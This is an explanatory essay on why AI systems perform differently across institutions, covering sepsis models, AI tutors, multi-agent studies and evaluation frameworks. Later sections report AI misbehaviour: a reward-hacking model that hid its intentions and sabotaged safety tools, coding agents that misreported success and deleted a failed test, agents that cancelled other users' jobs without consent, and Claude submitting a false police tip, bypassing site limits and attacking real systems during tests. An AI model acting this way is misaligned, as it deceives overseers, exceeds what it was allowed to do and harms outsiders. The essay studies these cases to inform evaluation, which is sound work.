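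The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's to how each defined sepsis and its onset, so the gap doesn't show that the model worked elsewhere and failed in Michigan. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened, so the model got no credit for identifying cases that staff already knew about.

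The definition of sepsis can change a model's measured performance even when everything else stays the same. Dutta and colleagues scored one model on the same 198,494 visits under three standard definitions and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The unit of counting also changed the result in the four-system study, where Michigan's AUROC was 0.82 when the researchers counted each visit once but 0.72 when they counted every prediction made during a stay.

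To isolate the effect of the setting, evaluators have to hold the model, the definition and the method constant. Wong, Currey and colleagues did this for the original version, which ran silently at all four health systems while version 2 raised the alarms. Its coefficients are fixed, so all four ran the same model, yet its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. This is strong evidence that settings matter, because the remaining explanations are differences in patients, records and how each hospital delivers care.

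Other tests of the original version had also given mixed results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published AUROCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic released version 2 in 2022, with a different algorithm that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

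### Different instructions, data sources and tools

Institutions also make choices about the software around a model, such as the score at which a sepsis model triggers an alarm. One hospital can't safely copy this threshold from another. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have had fewer false alarms but missed more patients.

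The written instructions given to a language model can also affect its results. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without the AI. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. Two schools using the same model could therefore see different exam results depending on how they set it up.

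Data sources can also affect the model's performance. If one benefits agency connects the model to this year's eligibility rules and another to last year's, the summaries will present different facts as decisive.

A change to the software does not always change how much students use it. In January 2026, Khan Academy, an education non-profit, made its AI tutor, Khanmigo, open automatically during exercises instead of only when students clicked an icon. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it.

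### What users leave out, trust and ignore

A model's answers depend on the details it is given about a case. In an Oxford study, Bean and colleagues gave members of the public medical scenarios and had them use language models to work out what might be wrong and what to do. The models did far better when given the scenarios directly than participants did with the models' help, partly because participants left out relevant details. A clinic where a nurse enters each patient's history may get better answers than a website where patients describe their own symptoms, even if both use the same model.

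A good model might compensate by asking the right questions, but this is a separate skill. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 8 human experts and 14 medical trainees in psychiatric interviews with simulated patients. The best model scored 3.72 for professional interviewing, which includes gathering information efficiently, while the experts scored 4.25. However, the best model outscored the experts on diagnostic rigour, 3.14 to 2.54. Real patients might be harder or easier to interview.

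Over-trust can also make a tool's results depend on its users. FutureEd, an education think tank, reports on a randomised trial in which some teachers received an AI teaching assistant. Their students felt less motivated to learn. The harm was greatest for students whose teachers had been weaker before the trial, and those students also scored lower on their final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suggested that teachers might be using AI as a crutch. If so, the same tool would do more damage in a school with weaker teachers.

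Other users hardly use the AI. In the trial of Khanmigo by Oreopoulos and Low, 96% of students wrote to the tutor at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Use also differs between places. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when the plan was two 30-minute sessions.

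### Workload and incentives

Staff can have good reason to ignore an AI system. If checking an alarm about a missing letter takes 15 minutes, the agency with mostly new claims spends 65 hours on its 260 alarms and finds 180 missing letters, or about 22 minutes per letter found. The agency with mostly renewals spends 29 hours on 116 alarms and finds 18, or about 97 minutes per letter found. Caseworkers with a quota of claims to close are much more likely to give up on the alarms at the second agency. Once they do, nobody acts on the 18 correct alarms either, so the software's sensitivity no longer matters.

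*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an alert introduced at a hospital where an earlier process had produced so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged. The hospital team therefore chose a threshold for the new alert that would limit false alarms, and accepted that it caught 76% of cases instead of the 80% they had aimed for. A hospital with more staff to check alarms might have chosen a different threshold and caught more cases with the same model.

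Case mix and workload therefore reinforce each other. At the four health systems in the 2026 study, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alarms to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours would reduce interruptions, but most of the remaining alarms would still be false.

### Change over time

Conditions at a single institution can also change over time. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alarms from Epic's original model. From three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after, the share of patients with an alarm on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alarms rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alarms off after nurses complained.

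The study did not measure whether the alarms were right. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alarms may have been justified. Conditions also do not always change this quickly. Dutta and colleagues looked for a decline in accuracy over almost six months in 2024 and found none.

Performance can also differ because suppliers often update language models while they are in use. In a trial of Google's Gemini in schools in Sierra Leone, students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and then Gemini 3.0 Pro for three. The trial therefore did not measure the effect of either version alone, although its result may be a fair guide to what a school would experience.

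### Two trials of AI tutors

The Sierra Leone trial found a much larger benefit than the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on the Sierra Leone trial, in which researchers randomly chose half of 48 mathematics classes in 12 schools to use Gemini. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose which grades in each of 18 schools would use Khanmigo. Both studies report the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

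| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Grades 7 and 8, in regular mathematics classes | Grades 6 to 8, below grade level, in remedial sessions |
| AI tutor | Gemini's Guided Learning feature | Khanmigo, alongside Khan Academy exercises |
| How students used it | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned around it | During individual practice, mostly when they chose to |
| Comparison group | Usual lessons without Gemini | Usual sessions, with other mathematics software at 14 of the 18 schools |
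| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years |
| Effect | 0.26 | 0.06 to 0.08 per school year |

Students in the Sierra Leone trial used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, more than the researchers had asked for. Their teachers planned each lesson and led a discussion after it, and Google and Fab AI consider this contribution essential. However, no class used Gemini without this support, so the trial can't show how much the teachers added.

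The difference could also be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval in Sierra Leone (0.03 to 0.49) includes the Tennessee results. Other possible explanations are that the comparison groups and the products differed. Many of the Tennessee students without Khanmigo had other software to practise with, and Khanmigo may have contributed little, because the gains resembled those from Khan Academy exercises without AI.

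Differences in students' starting levels may account for much of the gap. In Sierra Leone, the effect was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation increase in a student's starting score. The Tennessee students in the comparison group started about 0.67 standard deviations below the average for their grade. If the same pattern applied to them, Gemini's effect would be 0.26 − (0.195 × 0.67), or about 0.13. That would explain around two-thirds of the gap without any difference in the product or the teaching. This estimate is rough because the two groups took different tests and their averages are not equivalent.

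Even within one trial, the measured effect depends on what the evaluator counts. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, wrote in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wanted to focus on a gain of 0.14, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. The trial's lower figures include students who left the remedial sessions as they improved, so they are a better guide for a district deciding whether to offer the programme.

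One way to isolate the effect of the setting is to keep the product the same and vary the support around it. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal did this in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, a study of 83 government boarding schools in India that all had access to Khan Academy. They tested whether more structured help with using it would raise learning, and found large gains.

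### The 28 deployment cases

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue that such gaps are systematic. They present 28 cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law of systems that they say scored well on benchmarks but disappointed in use. They blame evaluators for measuring a convenient substitute for what matters, measuring too early to see lasting effects, and reporting averages that hide poor performance for some groups.

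One strong case is an algorithm that predicted patients' healthcare costs and treated these as a measure of medical need. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Predicting costs more accurately would not have corrected this, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

However, the collection is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Mondal and Bhardwaj do not explain how they chose the cases, and they present every one as showing a gap. The paper doesn't give the total number of deployments, so readers can't tell whether the 28 failures came from 30 deployments or 3,000. It also gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places.

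Many of the cases are not about generative AI in use, despite the paper's subtitle. They include a 2014 study of heart monitors, a criminal-sentencing score, and memory experiments from 2006 and 2011. Mondal and Bhardwaj infer from the memory experiments that AI summaries could harm learning. In the entry for Epic's sepsis model, they write that external validation showed high or reasonable performance, which contradicts both the 2021 study and the paper's main text.

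Only about three of the cases involve a system that had problems outside the data or institution it came from: Epic's model, a set of COVID-19 X-ray classifiers, and IBM's Watson for Oncology, which reflected one institution's treatment preferences. The collection is useful as a list of things that can go wrong, but it provides little evidence of how much a given model's performance will vary between institutions. The four-system sepsis study provides much better evidence of that.

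### Whether stronger models will close the gaps

One could object that these differences will disappear as models improve. A weak model relies on cues that happen to work in one hospital, while a stronger one could learn what sepsis looks like everywhere, read a crooked scan, or ask a patient about a symptom they forgot to mention.

Good evidence supports part of this. The range of AUROCs across the four health systems narrowed from 0.65–0.84 with version 1 of Epic's model to 0.82–0.92 with version 2, which was better at every site. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports a similar pattern within one hospital. Several common signs of sepsis were informative in some departments but not in others. Simple fixed-rule scores became less accurate where the signs they used were less informative, while machine-learning models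 lost less accuracy.

However, all four health systems had tuned version 2 on their own patients, so local adjustment may explain some of the improvement. The comparison may also favor version 2 because only its alarms were live. An alarm can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis relied partly on those orders. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis, which makes a large distortion unlikely. The share of alarms that were correct still varied twofold among the health systems, from 13% to 26%, as it had with the original version, from 7% to 14%.

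The formula shows why that gap is hard to close. With sensitivity still at 90%, improving the specificity of the missing-letter detector would have these effects:

| Specificity | Alarms that are right when 20% of files lack a letter | Alarms that are right when 2% do |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 16% |
| 99% | 96% | 65% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 95% |

A detector with a tenth as many false alarms would still be far less reliable at the second agency than at the first. The difference nearly disappears only when false alarms are extremely rare.

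Some causes lie outside the model. It cannot use a blood test that the laboratory has not run, although it could prompt staff to order one. It also cannot be right at every institution if they disagree about the right answer. Of the visits that Dutta and colleagues studied, 5,832 involved sepsis under a definition common in research, but only 2,366 did under the definition used for US hospital quality reports. If a model detected sepsis perfectly under the research definition, at most 41% of its alarms would be correct under the other.

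Students who don't want help from a tutor may not want it from a better one. Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, quotes Oreopoulos as saying that the AI tutor Khanmigo is "ready to go" for a keen student, but that most students don't use it as a tutor. Some of them might do so if the model were more capable, or the school might have to build its lessons around the tool.

Over-trust could get worse as models improve, because people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one. If the benefits agency lifts its 30-page limit, it will make about 5 wrong decisions a week, with caseworkers catching half of the omissions. A new model that omits half as many facts should reduce this to 2.5 if caseworkers still catch half. But if they come to trust the new model and catch only one omission in ten, the agency will make 4.5 wrong decisions a week and lose most of the benefit of the better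 model.

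## Whether safety belongs to the model or to its setting

A model that performs differently at two institutions may also be safe at one and dangerous at the other. An early statement of this view came from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without first specifying a context. If they are right, the developer's safety tests can't tell the benefits agency whether a model is safe for its caseworkers and claimants. Their argument has four premises:

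1. The same output can be harmless or harmful, depending on who receives it and what they do with it.
2. The model often lacks the information that would distinguish the two cases.
3. Without this information, the model must either help in both cases or refuse in both.
4. People and software outside the model often have the information, or can get it.

Therefore, safety depends largely on the setting, and most defences against misuse belong outside the model.

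One of their examples is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse a lot of normal correspondence. But an email scanner can inspect the attachment, and a company that hosts the model can look at hundreds of requests from the same account.

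### A question about a drug dose

Suppose a pharmacist checking a prescription and a teenager thinking about an overdose both ask for the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller. The same correct answer helps the pharmacist and could endanger the teenager. The pharmacist also has training, the patient's record and dispensing software that warns about high doses, which would help if the answer were wrong. A pharmacist would probably notice a figure ten times too high, but a parent with a sick child might not.

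Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses drug doses as an example of a request that can lead to unintended harm. It describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. If the input is only the question about the dose, there may be no single right response, so the evaluator has to add information about who is asking.

The weakest premise is that the model must help both people or refuse both. A distressed teenager may give some sign of it, and a model can respond to that. Say a model flags 80% of dose questions from people at risk and wrongly flags 2% of the others. With invented numbers for three settings, the results would be:

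| Per 10,000 dose questions | People at risk | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital pharmacy | 1 | 1 | 200 | Under 1% |
| General chatbot | 20 | 16 | 200 | 7% |
| Youth crisis line | 1,000 | 800 | 180 | 82% |

A crisis line could reasonably pass every flagged conversation to a counsellor. If the hospital did the same, it would mostly interrupt its pharmacists. The general chatbot could repeat the dose printed on the packet and say where to get help, which would barely inconvenience other users. Developers can make a model better at spotting distress, and that helps in all three settings, but each setting needs its own rule for how to respond once distress is spotted.

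The hospital can also tell the model that its users are pharmacists who have logged in. This works because the hospital has no reason to mislead the model. An attacker can leave out the context or invent it, so the argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay is mainly about misuse and that the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that some content, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, and that studying models makes sense when the worry is wrong medical or legal advice.

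### Hazards that travel with the model

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a direct reply, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The case for working on the model is clearest when a developer publishes its weights. Any dangerous knowledge the model has is then released with them, and anyone can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or account checks.

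In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US centre, then called CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its safeguards did not block work on cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot changed the model itself. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, while trying to preserve general coding skill.

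Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and every downloaded copy has the same reduction, which no filter around the model could have achieved. But the cuts removed only about a sixth of the 57 points that the score would otherwise have gained from one version to the next. One likely reason is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, at which K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on one test. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that harmful uses are hard to remove from a model without removing useful ones.

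Another part of their essay is more dated. In 2024 they pointed out that information about making pathogens was readily available online, and they judged that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities. A model that can exploit most of the flaws in a test does the work itself rather than just passing on information that an attacker could have looked up. Their method of measuring how much risk a model adds to what existing tools already allow is still sound, but the cybersecurity risk needs to be reassessed with current models.

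A model can also keep a tendency to cheat or deceive when its setting changes. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes an Anthropic study of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training by cheating on its tasks. An experimental model trained on coding tasks went on to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do either.

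This kind of behaviour also occurs in ordinary work. Transluce, a research organisation, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). One agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert. The premise that harm depends on the recipient hardly applies here, because almost anyone who relied on that report would be worse off.

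How often a model behaves badly still depends on the situation, and can differ between tests and real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its success rate, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong. A developer can therefore find a tendency in the model, but the rate it measures may differ from the rate an institution will see.

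### Teams of agents

If safety were purely a property of the model, several copies of a safe model working together should be as safe as one. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the AI had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

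The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals, so the AI had to choose how much safety to give up for lower costs. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so even perfect software would have to treat 27 of them to reach 95%. The average cost would then be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100, or $1,445.

In some runs, a single agent did the whole task. In other runs, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight others, all using the same model. The researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times per model. They also ran a second task, building a news recommender, where safety meant keeping misinformation out of the top 50 articles.

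| Model | Drop in sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent | Drop in news safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 12 to 17 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Neither testing the agent alone nor testing the team on a different task would have predicted its result.

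Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and less likely to fix a danger when they found one. Across the five models, a single agent caught more of the sepsis cases than a team did, by 24 percentage points. The difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers compared runs that were alike in whether agents tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. Diffusion of responsibility explained the news recommender results less well.

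Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification for the whole project and give one agent the responsibility and authority to enforce it. Neither measure changes the model. The gaps may not be typical in size, because the researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had found a gap. The teams' software also cost less to run, so a hospital would have to decide for itself how much worse the result was.

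In that study, all the agents shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each user a separate agent and had the agents compete for something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. It compared this arrangement with a single coordinator that served every user, using 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and up to five models in each setting. The coordinator did better in every setting, though not with every model in every version of the clinic.

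| Claude Opus 5, share of the best possible result | Coordinator | Team whose agents can exchange messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Queue of software changes | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% |

The clinic's calendar was full, so an agent could book an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment. Missing information explained few of the failures. When the details of a case arrived over several calls and the Opus 5 team failed to book the patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end 80% of the time.

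Three extra instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The same instructions raised the Claude Sonnet 5 team's rate from 65.3% to 91.8%. A clinic using Sonnet 5 would have gained far more from adding these instructions than from switching to Opus 5.

Software around the model could also help. In the fourth setting, agents placed group orders, and some users had safety reasons for their requests, such as needing to eat early because of medication. Agents often completed an order before reading the message that contained the request. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 orders with and without a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The agent honoured the request in 73% of the orders with the rule and 46% without it.

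The same study also contains good evidence that safety depends on the model. With the same computing budget to share, GPT and Qwen agents shut down or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. The exact figures are uncertain because Sonnet 5 also judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. But a difference this large in the same setting is hard to explain without differences between the models.

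*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of arrangement more cleanly. In its experiment, groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity, and each agent received a number along with its instructions. The researchers used the same collection of numbers and prompts in two versions, one where all nine agents in a group had the same number and one where their numbers differed. With two of the models, individual agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both versions, but the groups completed markedly different amounts of work, a difference that testing agents one at a time would have missed.

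### What live access adds to a test

Mistakes in all these experiments harmed no one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools.

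IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields blank. This would only have been a failed test on a copy of the website, but on the real one it could have misled an investigation. Anthropic considers the impact of all the cases it has found to be minimal.

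Live access can reveal behaviour that a simulation would miss, because real websites have forms and restrictions that a test designer may not think to include. But with live access, the model's actions can also affect people who never agreed to take part. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but evaluators now have to anticipate such forms and restrictions and build them into simulations.

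More serious incidents earlier in the year show that the model and the setting can both be at fault. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later edited the record of one incident to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that the systems were real. The model kept attacking them, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

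### Where to test each hazard

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no test of a model alone can show that it is safe for every use, though such a test can show that it is dangerous in many uses. They recommend something similar when they propose red teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a system fail or break its rules, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Their disagreement with Cullen is therefore smaller than the titles suggest, and is mostly about which hazards to address in the model and which in its setting.

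McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe two traditions of safety work that fit this division. Safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, which the paper calls downstream safety. Upstream safety concerns hazards that do not depend on the application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. Some downstream hazards appear before a system goes into use and others only afterwards, so an institution needs three groups:

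| Where to test | Hazards | Why |
|---|---|---|
| In the model, once per version | Dangerous knowledge; content that is harmful whoever receives it; a tendency to cheat or deceive | Every institution that uses this version gets the same weights |
| In each system | Answers unsuited to its users; facts lost to a page limit; checks that no agent in a team carries out; forms submitted without permission | These depend on instructions, tools and how the work is divided |
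| In use | Staff who stop checking; harmful purposes spread over many requests; very rare faults | These depend on habits and on large numbers of cases |

Tests for dangerous knowledge, including CAISI's national security tests, need to give the model good tools, because it can do more with them than without them. If someone trains the model further, the evaluator has to repeat the tests.

A tendency to deceive belongs in the first row. If a model deceives its users in one test, every institution has reason to worry, but a model that passes may still have the tendency. A model with a 1% chance of deceiving users in each run would get through 300 independent runs without doing so about 5% of the time, and its rate might be higher in another setting. The benefits agency should therefore reject a model that fails the developer's tests, but before accepting one that passes, it should run a shorter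 test with its own instructions and tools.

Some faults are too rare for any affordable test to catch reliably. If one summary in 10,000 contains an invented medical diagnosis, a test on 1,000 files has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The agency handles about 52,000 claims a year, so it should expect about five invented diagnoses annually. It will find them only if someone keeps comparing summaries with files once the system is in use.

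## Turning an institution's needs into things that can be measured

Before the benefits agency tests anything, it has to decide what counts as a good or bad result. No affordable test covers everything it might care about, such as invented diagnoses, whether caseworkers still open the file, and how long claimants wait. Holmes and colleagues describe three problems that tend to follow when an institution skips this decision.

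One problem with counting only wrong decisions is that an agency may blame the wrong cause. In the earlier example, wrong decisions rose from 11 to 20 a week when caseworkers came to trust the summaries and stopped catching most omissions. The agency might conclude that the model was at fault and buy one that omits half as many facts. That would reduce wrong decisions to about 16 a week, whereas getting caseworkers to check as they used to would bring them back to 11.

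Another problem is weak proxies, which are convenient measures used in place of what the institution cares about. Suppose the agency judges the summaries by how rarely caseworkers correct them. Few corrections could mean the summaries are good or nobody is checking, so the summaries will seem to improve when caseworkers get too busy to check them.

A measure can also be accurate but have little to do with the decision at hand. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that investigates credit-card fraud. The system's developers evaluated it on 500 investigations, focusing on how much evidence it recovered, whether its logic was consistent and how much text it processed. A bank deciding whether to use the system would also want to know how long each decision takes, what it costs, and whether the system is right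 as often as its stated confidence implies.

### From a vague concern to a measurement

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or media bias. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from political science that separates four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that includes indicators, the observable signs that count towards the concept. The third level is the measurement instruments, such as instructions for data labellers, and the fourth is the measurements themselves.

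Wallach and colleagues' main example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator chooses the groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, then lists patterns to count, such as comparing a group to animals. People with disabilities might object that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational". That objection is much easier to make to a written definition than to scoring software. Wallach and colleagues think AI evaluators often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which hides such choices from everyone except specialists.

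*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) offers a template for describing a measurement. An evaluator should be able to state four things: the amount being measured, the concept, the instances, and the population they come from. For the benefits agency, this could be the number (amount) of omitted medical facts (concept) in 500 summaries (instances) drawn from all claims received in a year (population).

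### Context specification

Context specification is a way of reaching such definitions for one institution's use of an AI system. Holmes and colleagues illustrate it with the hypothetical rail operator that wants to rank applicants for controller posts. The system also has a chatbot that human resources (HR) staff can ask about candidates. The process goes as follows:

1. **Inputs.** The evaluators find out who will use, oversee or be affected by the system, what it is for, and what rules and constraints apply. For the rail operator, they use organisation charts, the vendor's documents and internal emails.
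2. **Elicitation.** They ask people what matters to them, through interviews, workshops or surveys, and map how the work is done now. A language model can help by summarising policies and suggesting topics to discuss.
3. **Systematic definition.** They group the concerns and turn them into named constructs. Each description should be precise and neutral enough for different people to understand it in the same way.
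4. **Preliminary indicators.** They describe how the system's behaviour might lead to an outcome through the people who use it. One possibility is that staff read the chatbot's summary first and see the application in its light. They then list what an observer could look for.
5. **The Context Brief.** This document records the results, along with the decisions to be made and the main uncertainties. It also notes which evidence a computer test could supply and which requires watching people work.

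The indicators in the brief are candidates, and the evaluators choose the final metrics later, when they design the test. The table follows two of the rail managers' questions through the process. Entries marked "paper" come from Holmes and colleagues, and those marked "illustration" are invented here because the paper does not provide them.

| | Rework | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's question | "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?" (paper) | "Are employees over-relying on the tool and losing critical skills?" (paper) |
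| Construct | Productivity (paper) | Over-reliance (paper) |
| Indicator | Hours spent on applications that staff reopen after the first ranking (illustration) | How often staff override the ranking, and in which direction; whether they read the summary or the application first (paper) |
| Where to observe it | The HR software's log and the hiring manager's diary (illustration) | The same log, and an observer sitting with HR staff (illustration) |

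The step from "rework" to "productivity" loses something, because a manager could measure productivity in ways that leave rework out. With invented figures, the operator's staff might spend this long on each vacancy:

| Hours per vacancy | Before | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| HR staff read and rank applications | 12 | 5 |
| HR staff reopen applications after the first ranking | 1 | 4 |
| Hiring manager queries the shortlist | 2 | 5 |
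| Total | 15 | 14 |

Time spent on ranking falls by 58%, but total time falls by only 7% because much of the work has moved to later steps and to the hiring manager. An evaluator who measured only ranking time would therefore overstate the time saved.

The rail example shows the format better than it shows what elicitation can discover. Its four questions, which also cover liability and who benefits, appear almost word for word in a paper by Schwartz and Waters as questions that decision-makers in general might ask. The concern most specific to railways is that the tool's selection criteria may not match the skills controllers need when services are disrupted, and it appears only in the sample brief. This concern could matter more than any of the four questions for a safety-critical post, but it has no construct of its own.

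*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluation into six stages, starting with context specification. In one example, evaluators turn a school's worry that teachers will defer to a chatbot into an observable behaviour. They define deference as a change in how teachers review content and make decisions, and then track how often a teacher checks AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes.

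### The NIST and Carnegie Mellon worksheet

*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) starts from common uses of AI in a sector. The team, from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, designed a worksheet with six parts: the use case, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected impacts, and the metrics. Users include indirect users, such as people whose loan applications a loan officer assesses with AI. Impacts include both benefits and risks.

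The team first tried the worksheet with experts in healthcare, content moderation and intelligence analysis, then used it to interview 17 experts from US financial services organisations, including some of the country's largest financial institutions. They met two to four people from each organisation at a time, usually for an hour, and asked for their top uses of AI that were not trade secrets. The experts named six uses: cyber defence, software development, combining information on financial crimes, filing suspicious activity reports, writing credit memos and supporting call-centre staff.

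All six uses are internal. The experts stressed that their industry "can't get it wrong" with customers, and Choong and colleagues suggest the experts may have seen customer-facing uses as riskier or been reluctant to discuss them. The six may therefore leave out some of the uses that most need testing.

The team then used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, to expand the six uses into 107 scenarios. Researchers reviewed the output and adjusted the prompts at each of three stages, and two team members checked every scenario.

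Eighteen of the scenarios concern suspicious activity reports. A US bank files such a report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, when it suspects that a transaction involves crime. In one scenario, "Narrative generation assistance", AI helps write the part of the report that explains what happened. Choong and colleagues show the second and third stages only for two cybersecurity scenarios, so the table's entries for those stages are illustrations.

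| Stage | Element | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Title and description | AI helps write report narratives from the available case data (paper) |
| 2 | Direct and indirect users | The bank's investigator; the people named in the report and the police who read it (illustration) |
| 2 | Benefit and risk | Faster drafting; an invented or missing transaction (illustration) |
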